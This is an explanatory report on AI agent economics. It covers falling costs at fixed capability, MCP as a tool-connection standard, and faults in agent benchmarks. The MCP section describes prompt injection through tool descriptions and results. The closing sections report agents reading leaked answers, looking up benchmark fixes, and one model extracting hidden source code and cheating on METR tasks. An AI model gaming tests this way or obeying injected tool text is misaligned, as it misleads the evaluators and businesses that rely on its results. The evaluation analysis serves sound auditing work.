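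In *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 Epoch AI report, Emberson and Roodman also counted the tokens each model used. They estimated that the cost of a given level of performance fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports their most dramatic example. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop.

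The decline slows with time. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the cost of achieving a given score fell by 66% a quarter when a model first reached it (equivalent to about 75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (less than fivefold a year). Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. A shop whose refund agent relies on abilities that have been on sale for years should expect the slower rate.

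The 13-fold figure comes from benchmarks made up of maths problems, science questions and puzzles, none of which much resembles a 50-step dispute. Xataka therefore generalises too far when it explains the figure as the saving on doing the same task with a model from today instead of one from a year ago. Customers would also need to always switch to the cheapest model to get this saving. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that few do, and that companies may train models specifically for the tests.

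Zhu measured something closer to an official price index. He combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability estimate for each model, then fitted this equation to the models' list prices:

> ln(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect + error

If the month effect falls, a model of the same capability costs less than it did the month before. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The price of a model already on sale fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, so a shop that keeps the same model should expect almost none of it.

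| Study | What it holds constant | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A benchmark score | Tokens from the cheapest model | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark score | Running the benchmark | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | A benchmark score | Reaching the score, including tokens used | About 13-fold |
| Zhu | Estimated capability | Tokens from all models on sale | About 40%, or 1.7-fold |

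Zhu's result is smaller partly because he averaged over the whole market instead of following the cheapest model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even the lowest price per token fell by much less than the 92% that a 13-fold fall represents. It fell by 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57% among those above the top-quarter mark.

Token use probably explains some of the rest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes two models that each scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. Token prices alone would therefore show an increase, although the same score had become much cheaper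 to reach.

Zhu's 40% is also less certain than it looks. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Without six benchmarks that AI companies may have trained their models on, the estimate drops to 29% a year and its interval includes zero.

Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell. His estimates range from a 44% annual fall to a more than twofold annual rise, and every interval includes zero change. The November 2026 version of the paper withdraws the first version's per-task result. The data are weak because he had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach a score in Emberson and Roodman's data. Zhu's result is therefore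 not evidence against the 13-fold fall, and it doesn't show that the cost of agents' work stayed flat.

### Are hourly costs rising for the best agents?

We can't infer what the newest abilities cost from falling prices for older ones. In a December 2025 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord proposed measuring an agent's "hourly" cost, which is the cost of running it on a task at its 50% horizon divided by the hours a skilled person would need for that task.

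Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with spending. A later METR note (2026) also describes agents with a curve, which gives the score for any level of spending or the spending needed for any score. An agent therefore has no single hourly cost. At first, extra spending makes the horizon grow so quickly that the hourly cost falls. Past a point that Ord calls the sweet spot, each further gain costs more, and eventually the horizon stops growing.

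| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Skilled engineer | $120 | $120 |

At $350 an hour, one run of o3 on a 90-minute task costs $525. Half of those runs fail, so a success costs $1,050 before the cost of checking it, compared with $180 for the engineer.

Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even when each model was measured at its lowest hourly cost. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If he is right, METR's trend shows when an agent can first do a task, but businesses will have to wait longer for one that can do it at a sensible price.

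The evidence is thin, as Ord largely acknowledges. The correlation is weak, the chart covers few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date. METR also estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of the older o1, so the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 could be several times lower.

His method may also overstate the costs. The chart shows the most an agent may spend on any task, not what it typically spends. Raising the limit from $50 to $200 might let an agent finish a few eight-hour tasks, which lengthens its estimated horizon, while a typical two-hour task still costs $5. Dividing the $200 limit by a two-hour horizon would then give $100 an hour, 40 times the real figure of $2.50. One calculation of actual spending, based on METR's token records, puts successful runs near the 50% horizon at roughly 3% of the human cost, with no rise from older models to newer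 ones. That calculation may understate the costs, because agents tend to succeed on the tasks that are cheap for them.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026, mainly to a different essay by Ord about the cost of training models to reason, but also to his analysis of hourly costs. It objected that he had compared only models that were among the best available at release, so he missed how much cheaper their abilities became afterwards. It estimated that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

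Epoch AI's reply also gives reasons why the fall might slow or be less useful than it looks. Very small models may never have strong general abilities, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle. Such models also do especially well on benchmarks, so the fall may be slower for real work than on benchmarks.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord is asking about the newest abilities and Epoch AI about existing ones. A forecast depends on how long a new ability takes to get cheaper. The o3 example has to become 5.8 times cheaper to match the engineer, which would take 9 to 13 months at Epoch AI's rates. If the cost fell only as fast as Zhu's price per token, it would take about three and a half years. The shorter time seems more likely, because Zhu's figure leaves out savings from using fewer tokens, but nobody has established either rate for long agent jobs. Neither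 estimate includes the cost of checking the work, which doesn't fall when tokens get cheaper.

### List prices and bills in late 2026

Price competition increased in the summer of 2026. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. The cuts can't have been very widespread, because the median price change was zero among the 203 models Zhu could price in both July and August. In the autumn, Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 below Opus 5 and said the new model matched the more expensive Fable 5.1 on many tasks, according to Xataka. This fits Zhu's finding that customers save mainly by moving to a new model.

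Customers do not always pay list prices. Large companies negotiate discounts they rarely disclose, and subscribers buy a monthly allowance instead of individual tokens. Xataka notes that subscribers may feel their allowance runs out sooner with each new model, even as the cost of a given level of performance falls. Customers who pay by the token also pay for failed runs. A supplier that charged only for accepted results would take on that risk, but Bai and colleagues expect most suppliers to keep charging for use while the cost of a run is so hard to predict.

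Businesses may spend more on AI agents even as tokens get cheaper. Gartner forecasts that the cost of running the models in an agent-based process could rise more than fivefold by 2028 despite gains in efficiency, according to Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. If token prices fell by 40% a year for two years, a process would have to use about 14 times as many tokens for its cost to rise fivefold. That could happen if businesses gave agents much longer jobs, which might still be worth the money. To test the claim that agents will get cheaper, a forecaster would have to compare the full cost of a correct result, including checking, for the same job done to the same standard in different years.

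## Judging whether tool connections have been standardised

A refund agent has to read orders, courier records and payments to settle a dispute, and someone has to write and maintain each connection. If five AI assistants each need a separate connector for each of 200 tools, developers have to write 1,000 connectors. With one shared interface, each assistant and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of 205.

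Most of this saving goes to companies that sell assistants or tools. A shop with one agent and six tools needs six connectors without a standard and seven adapters with a standard. The shop gains only if the suppliers of its order and payment systems have already written adapters for other customers, so a standard is worth little to it until many other companies use it.

### How MCP carries a request

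The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the leading candidate for such a standard. Its *Architecture overview* describes three participants. The host is the AI application, such as a chat assistant or the shop's refund agent. A server is a program that offers tools or data, and it can run on the same computer as the host or on a supplier's. For each server, the host creates a separate client to handle the connection.

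An order lookup then works like this:

1. The client asks the order system's server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the inputs. The lookup might need one piece of text, the order number.
2. The host combines the lists from all its servers and passes them to the model.
3. When the model makes a tool call, the client sends the call to the server, along with the version of MCP the client uses and the features it supports.
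4. The server runs the lookup and returns the result.

A server can also request input from the user during a call. If the refund tool needs a confirmation, the server replies that it requires more input. The host asks the customer, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached.

MCP defines the form of these messages, but each supplier decides which tools to offer and what to call them. One order system might offer `find_order` and another `purchase_search`, with different inputs and different rules for when an order counts as delivered. An ordinary program would need new code to switch between them, whereas a language model can often adapt by reading the new descriptions. A fairly loose standard can therefore save more work for agents than for ordinary software. But the shop then depends on the model reading the descriptions correctly, and has to test the agent again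 after switching.

Hosts differ too. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) points out that MCP doesn't enforce a single way for applications to declare which servers they use. The protocol also lets each host decide how to manage the text it gives the model, so the same server may work better in one assistant than in another.

### From Anthropic's project to a shared one

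Anthropic built MCP for its own teams and released it in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google DeepMind soon after, according to Wallman's *Why Avaya Is Investing in Open AI Foundations* (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that oversees many open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported the protocol by then.

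OpenAI made an earlier, failed attempt at a standard with ChatGPT plugins, launched in March 2023. A company published a file describing its service and the requests it accepted, and ChatGPT used the file to determine when to call the service, much as a model does with MCP. Microsoft announced that it would use the same format. But OpenAI closed the plugins in April 2024 in favour of custom versions of ChatGPT, and developers who had built for the plugin store had to start again.

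Plugins therefore failed because they depended on one company's product and that company changed its plans, not because they lacked the right technical idea. If Anthropic lost interest in MCP today, its competitors could keep using and developing it. Plugins also show that a promise of support from another large company is weak evidence that a standard will last.

The current MCP specification, the fifth, dates from 28 July 2026. In earlier versions, client and server began with a handshake and could keep a session open, so the server had to store information about each client between calls. Now each request contains everything the server needs to process it, so a busy supplier can run many copies of its server and let any of them answer, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. If a server needs to track something, such as a half-finished return, it gives the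 model a reference to send back with the next call.

### Which alternatives compete with MCP

Developers often discuss several other formats as rivals to MCP, but some of them do a different job.

| Approach | What it covers | Does it compete with MCP? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent | Messages and tasks passed between agents | Partly |
| Agent Skills | Folders of written instructions, sometimes with small programs | Partly |
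| AGENTS.md | A file of instructions for coding agents working on a project | No |
| Command-line tools | Programs an agent runs by typing commands | Yes |
| Direct interfaces | A supplier's own interface, connected with custom code | Yes |

Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 to let agents communicate when they belong to different companies or run on different software. The refund agent might use it to ask a courier's agent to investigate a lost parcel, and use MCP to look up the order. The two protocols overlap, because a supplier can put an agent behind an MCP server and present it as a tool. MCP also has an extension for long-running work, in which the server returns a reference and the client checks back later. The overlap will grow if MCP develops further in that direction.

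An MCP server can give the agent a refund tool, while written instructions such as an Agent Skill can explain how the shop handles a damaged kettle. With Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, the agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions only when it needs them. A skill can also include a program, so it can sometimes replace a small MCP server. AGENTS.md, which OpenAI (2025) contributed to the same foundation as MCP, gives coding agents instructions for a particular project, such as how to run its tests. The foundation counted more than 60,000 open-source projects using AGENTS.md. This is little evidence of how hard it is to standardise connections to live systems, because AGENTS.md is just a text file and therefore easy to adopt.

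For coding agents, command-line tools are the strongest competitor to standardised tool connections. An agent that can type commands can use thousands of existing programs and read a program's help text when needed, instead of loading every description in advance. This suits a programmer's computer better than a shop, where a refund agent with command-line access could do far more damage than one with three approved tools. Many business systems also have no command-line program.

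A direct interface is often simplest for a shop with one agent and one order system. The shop's developer writes a short piece of code that turns the order system's existing interface into a tool, without an MCP server. MCP becomes more attractive when the shop wants several assistants to use the same system, or when the supplier already maintains an MCP server.

### Five tests of a standard

Suppliers call MCP the industry standard, but the phrase can mean anything from "many companies support it" to "any two products will work together". These five questions help to separate the two:

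- Have different teams built products that work together by following the specification?
- Can one company change or abandon it against the wishes of the others?
- Can anyone check whether a product follows it?
- Will a connection built today still work in a few years?
- How much real work goes through it?

**Independent implementations.** MCP does well here. Competing companies support it in their own products, and the project has official software libraries for several programming languages. But products that share a library don't provide independent evidence that the specification is clear. When the maintainers wrote tests for the libraries, they sometimes found that two supposedly compliant ones disagreed, according to the MCP proposal that made such tests compulsory. For example, a server can return the same result as text and as structured data, and the latest MCP roadmap says developers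 have handled this in different ways. If the order system puts "Refund pending" in one form and the amount in the other, the model may receive only one of them.

**Neutral governance.** Anthropic no longer owns the project alone, and an OpenAI employee, Nick Cooper, is one of the core maintainers, who decide on changes. The foundation had 146 members by February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and 190 by May (The Sociable, *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins*). The highest-ranking founding members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That rank costs $350,000 (Willison, 2025, *Agentic AI Foundation*). A director at Amazon Web Services chairs the governing board. This arrangement protects the large suppliers from each other much better than it protects a small shop from them.

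The Model Context Protocol project has a public conformance test suite and ranks its official libraries by the results. According to the project's *SDK Tiers*, a library must pass every applicable test for Tier 1 and 80% for Tier 2, while Tier 3 has no minimum. The scores leave out experimental features, extensions and any test whose correctness someone has formally disputed. Each library's team runs the tests and publishes the results, but a working group decides the tier.

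Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in August 2026 the official PHP library passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Almost all the failures involved authorisation, the process by which a client gets permission to use a server. So a supplier could use the library to offer tools, but a developer would have trouble using it to connect an agent to protected systems, a difference that the label "supports MCP" would not show.

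The maintainers now require a test for any change that affects how programs communicate before the change can become final, which should stop the suite from falling behind the specification. Anyone can run the suite on their own software, but the tiers apply only to the official libraries, so a shop still has to ask its supplier for results.

MCP is weakest on **stable versions**. Its maintainers published five versions in 20 months, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate post calls the fifth the largest revision since launch. That version removed the handshake and sessions and deprecated five other features. The Model Context Protocol proposal for a feature lifecycle says the project previously retired features case by case, without a general rule.

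The maintainers must now give at least twelve months' notice before they remove a feature. Old connections also don't stop working immediately. GitHub (2026), which supported the new version five days early, noted that the main libraries still work with older versions. According to the release announcement, though, some developers will have to do some work to migrate, especially those who relied on session identifiers.

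The maintainers have moved the release of the next version from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and it will be the first in a six-monthly cycle. They plan to redesign how servers return the results of tool calls, one of the most basic parts of the protocol. The text-and-structured-data problem goes back to the June 2025 version. Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025) describes that version as focusing partly on structured outputs. If a server built for the July 2026 version still works unchanged in the leading assistants in mid-2028, the case for calling MCP stable will be much stronger.

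**Measured use.** The most common adoption figures don't measure use. The foundation counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers in December 2025, but a published server may have no users. Download counts for the official libraries can overstate use, because automated systems can download the same library every time a programmer tests a change.

The download figures don't quite agree either. On the same day in July 2026, the release announcement put monthly downloads at close to half a billion, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put them at more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. The Sociable reported 110 million in May. That figure was probably several months old, since Anthropic's figures imply roughly 100 million a month at the start of the year. A forecaster who compared it with the July figures would conclude that downloads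 had roughly quadrupled in two months.

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has better evidence than download counts because its figure measures use. Its director of AI strategy, Austin Parker, said in the July announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' monthly interactive queries, which he attributes to the adoption of MCP. But the figure comes from one company with technically skilled customers, and it was published in a collection of endorsements for the new version. The most useful figure would be the share of all agents' tool calls that go through MCP rather than a direct interface or a command line.

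MCP is therefore a standard in that the main suppliers support the same protocol, but it does not yet guarantee that any two products will keep working together for years. The shop can test whether MCP makes it easy to switch order systems by recording how many hours of programming it takes to connect the refund agent to a different one. If both systems' suppliers offer MCP servers and the switch still takes three weeks, the standard has not solved the shop's problem.

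### What official standards bodies are doing

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that people may be slow to adopt agents if they can't trust them or connect them to other systems. NIST planned to support industry-led standards, help communities maintain open-source protocols, and fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. It did not propose its own protocol. It asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned to hold meetings from April about barriers to adoption in particular industries.

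This approach makes it less likely that an American government standard will replace MCP. It also means NIST's involvement is not an official endorsement of MCP. NIST could have more influence on security, where a bank or hospital may want guidance from a public body before it lets an agent act for a customer.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an international body that develops internet standards, has a more direct role. MCP uses OAuth, the IETF's framework for giving one program limited access to another. Other internet software already relies on OAuth, so this part of MCP is better established than the newer parts. The MCP maintainers are also working with two IETF groups on ways for an agent to prove who it is and whom it acts for.

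### Problems a shared connector leaves in place

**Tool descriptions take up space in the model's context.** A host that connects to a server with a hundred tools may give the model all hundred descriptions before the customer has asked anything. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap post, models also tend to get worse at choosing tools as the list grows.

If the shop connects 200 tools and each description takes 200 tokens, the descriptions add 40,000 tokens to every step. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used for the earlier 50-step dispute, the first reading costs $0.16 and the 49 cached readings cost about $0.78. The cost of the run would rise from $2.00 to $2.94, even if the agent used only three of the tools. The maintainers want servers to show a small selection of tools first and reveal more as the agent needs them. Some hosts can already load tools gradually, and the shop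 could also connect fewer.

**A tool can meet the standard and still work badly.** The schema lets software check that an order number is a piece of text, but not that the tool's description is accurate or that the tool returns the right order. A refund tool that reports success before the bank has accepted the payment could pass every conformance test. A server's developer can label its tools as read-only or destructive, which might help the shop decide which calls need an employee's approval, but the shop shouldn't rely on those labels unless it trusts the developer.

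**Authentication often depends on a person being present.** MCP's authorisation process is designed for someone to approve access in a browser. A refund agent that works overnight has nobody to do this, so many servers rely on keys that a developer pastes into the settings, or on long-lasting access tokens. Anyone who copies such a key could use the agent's access until the shop notices and cancels it. The July version added several checks against misuse, but agents still lack a standard way to identify themselves and pass limited permissions to other agents. The release announcement also says that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, so MCP began by standardising the part of the job that takes them less time.

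**Tool output can contain instructions.** The model reads tool descriptions and results as text, alongside the shop's own rules. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), which assesses the risks of open-source MCP servers, describes how hosts put the names and descriptions that servers supply directly into the model's context. A dishonest supplier, or a stranger whose message ends up in a tool's result, can include text that tries to redirect the agent. The agent may act on this text even when the protocol works perfectly. A direct interface has the same weakness, but a standard that makes it easy to add servers also brings in more text that nobody has checked. The shop can limit the damage by giving the agent few permissions and requiring approval for large refunds.

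### Does a shared interface make agents more reliable?

Several benchmarks test agents on real MCP servers instead of simulated tools. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 servers for tasks such as navigation, financial analysis and managing code. It checks whether the agent completed the task, such as counting the rows in a database correctly, rather than how convincing its answer sounds. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that GPT-5 with high reasoning effort succeeded on 44.16% of tasks and Grok-4 on 33.33%.

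Those models are more than a year old, so the scores don't show how well agents use MCP in late 2026. But the two were 11 percentage points apart, so a common interface didn't make all models equally good at using tools. The paper attributes many of the failures to unfamiliar tools. Even a very capable model can misuse a server with ambiguous input rules or a long list of tools.

An agent's score on MCP servers doesn't show whether MCP causes failures or helps, because the agent might do just as badly or as well with direct connections. Scores from different benchmarks also aren't interchangeable just because the benchmarks use the same protocol. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), itself a benchmark, cites at least seven others built around MCP, and comparing their results raises the wider problem of evaluation standards.

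A standard could plausibly improve reliability, because an unfamiliar format can make an otherwise capable agent fail. Raj and colleagues found that requiring XML instead of JSON cut one agent's accuracy to 0.1%. If every supplier uses the same message format, AI companies can train their models on it and developers can fix faults once in a shared library. This would mostly reduce errors in how agents call tools. An agent that misreads the refund policy will still make that mistake even if the connector works perfectly, and an agent with 200 tools to choose from may make more mistakes than it did with three.

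To find out which effect is larger, a tester could give the same model the same refund requests through an MCP server, a direct interface and a command-line program, with the same functions and permissions in each. The tester would run each request several times, then compare how often all runs of a request succeeded and how much each correct result cost. A second comparison could add 100 irrelevant tools to the MCP version. If MCP did no better than the others with the small set of tools and worse with the large one, its benefit would be easier connection, and the shop would need another way to improve reliability.

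## Judging whether agent evaluations can be compared and trusted

One supplier reports that its refund agent solves 92% of the tasks in a customer-service benchmark, and a rival reports 86%. The first agent may be better, or it may only have had a longer time limit or a more lenient grader. The shop has to know how each supplier ran the test before it can compare the scores. It also has to know whether the test works before it can trust either one.

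### What two scores need to have in common

| What to match | How two tests of a refund agent could differ |
|---|---|
| Tasks | One supplier leaves out requests it considers unfair |
| Model | One supplier tested an earlier version with the same name |
| Scaffold | One agent has a calculator and can keep notes |
| Test harness | One restores the database after every task |
| Budget | One stops the agent after 30 steps, the other after 200 |
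| Number of runs | One reports the average of five runs, the other the best |
| Scoring rule | One checks only the final database, the other also checks that the customer agreed |

Published scores often differ on several of these. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier tests of the models it evaluated on nine agent benchmarks. Only two of the benchmarks had earlier tests of four or more of those models with the same scaffold.

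The scaffold alone can account for a gap like the one between the two suppliers. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, on which changing only the scaffold moved the overall pass rate by 4.9 to 7.2 percentage points, about a third of the spread between models.

Giving every model the same scaffold can still favor some models over others. On a web-navigation benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another. More reasoning effort doesn't reliably raise accuracy either, and in 21 of 36 comparisons it left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

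A score should be reported with the test date and the model's provider, because the model's name alone doesn't identify what a supplier tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the name, and that resellers may run compressed versions of it.

### Shared frameworks and their users

A shared framework keeps some of these conditions the same for everyone who uses it. Three of the best-known frameworks come from Princeton, the UK government and the developers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

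**Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL).** HAL, Princeton's evaluation harness, can run any scaffold that provides one simple Python function. It records every model call and its cost. Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. HAL is the official leaderboard for two of those benchmarks, but there is little evidence of wide use elsewhere. Its code had 281 GitHub stars, according to SourcePulse's *hal-harness*, but stars measure interest rather than use.

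**Inspect** is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites it as part of a growing set of tools that record runs in a standard format. Institute staff co-wrote the paper, so the citation is weak evidence that outsiders have adopted Inspect.

**Harbor** is a framework associated with Terminal-Bench that also runs other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, used it to compare eight coding agents. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) uses it for SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS fixed several faults in Harbor and then reproduced OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4. An outside group reproducing a supplier's own result is better evidence that scores can be compared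 than any number of users.

Users of the same framework can still choose different budgets, scaffolds and scoring rules, so they also have to report their choices. In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues called for log formats that work across tools, a public register of each benchmark's known faults, and the release of logs with every new model. By then, the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench had begun to publish logs.

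### Check that a correct answer can pass

A benchmark can contain tasks that even a perfect agent would fail. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues left out those 24. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 in their own audit, which they finished before learning of the first. Of these 25 tasks, nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy the agent had to follow, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

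When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that, on average, an agent solved only 1.6% of the faulty half in all five runs. The original score therefore badly understated how consistent the agents were.

OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, although experts had reviewed all 500 tasks before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. One hidden test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail.

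Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, already close to that limit. A forecaster who saw the scores level off might have concluded that coding agents had stopped improving, when the test had little room left to show improvement.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it had withdrawn that recommendation by early July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human supervision found faults in 27.4% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and a separate human review found faults in 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty.

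Overly strict tests and vague instructions in SWE-bench Pro can lower scores, while tests that check too little can raise them by letting incomplete solutions pass. The human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. Excluding those tasks, the human review found faults in about 25% of the benchmark and the automated review in about 23%. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, roughly in line with both reviews.

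The best models nevertheless reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If only 70% of its tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of that score came from faulty tasks. Agents could have passed most of these because the tests were weak, or because they already knew what the hidden tests required.

A buyer can look for faulty tasks by examining those that every agent fails and, especially, those that better agents fail more often than weaker ones. This search will mostly find tasks whose tests reject correct answers. To find tests that accept wrong answers, the buyer also has to check a sample of the passes. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit that found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests accept wrong answers.

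### Check whether the agent could find the answers

Princeton's team found three ways that its own GAIA agent could reach the answers:

- The file containing each question also contained the correct answer. The scaffold gave the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder where the full file was stored.
- The location of attached files included the name "GAIA", which told the agent which benchmark it was taking.
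- Copies of the answers were available online, and the agent often went straight to one.

The team removed the answers from the files, took the benchmark's name out of the file paths and blocked common sites that host GAIA. It also fixed faults that had made the agent look worse, including a missing software component that caused every task with an `.xlsx` spreadsheet to fail. Scores from before and after these changes are therefore not directly comparable, even though the questions are the same.

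A model can also learn the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting from a later release of the software. The hidden test required that setting, but the task description did not.

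On SWE-bench Pro, some agents copied the fix from the project's history. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, reported that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes involved looking up the fix. When Cursor blocked the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026).

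If both of Cursor's figures are right, Claude could apparently have solved most of the tasks whose answers it looked up, since its score fell by only about a sixth when the leak was closed. Counting how often an agent looks up answers therefore exaggerates how much the leak inflated its score. Rerunning the test with the leak closed gives a better estimate.

Leaks of benchmark answers into training data make a forecast too optimistic about new tasks. They can also exaggerate the rate of progress, because a model trained after a benchmark's release may have seen answers that an older model had not.

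### Check that both agents ran under the same harness

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores came from different harnesses. The harnesses also control what the model remembers, which is part of the scaffold in this terminology.

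With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

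Each headline score is the best result for its harness, so the two scores come from different levels of effort. But the gap is at least 35 points at every level ARC Prize tested. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Many articles compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had published the same comparison without mentioning this. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

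OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness understated what Sol could do. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) preserve reasoning and condense conversations. Tripling Sol's 7.8% would give it about 23%, so Astra would still be far ahead with similar settings. The improvement was therefore large, though the mixed comparison exaggerated it.

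The best harness depends on the forecast. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a business that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own software, though outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the harness. A forecaster who extends a trend should use scores from only one harness, because switching to a more helpful one partway through would look like faster progress.

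### Decide what counts as a success

An agent can pass a task by cheating. METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

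METR normally counts these attempts as failures. For Sol, it also calculated the 50% time horizon in two other ways:

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months, and it is entirely due to the choice of scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

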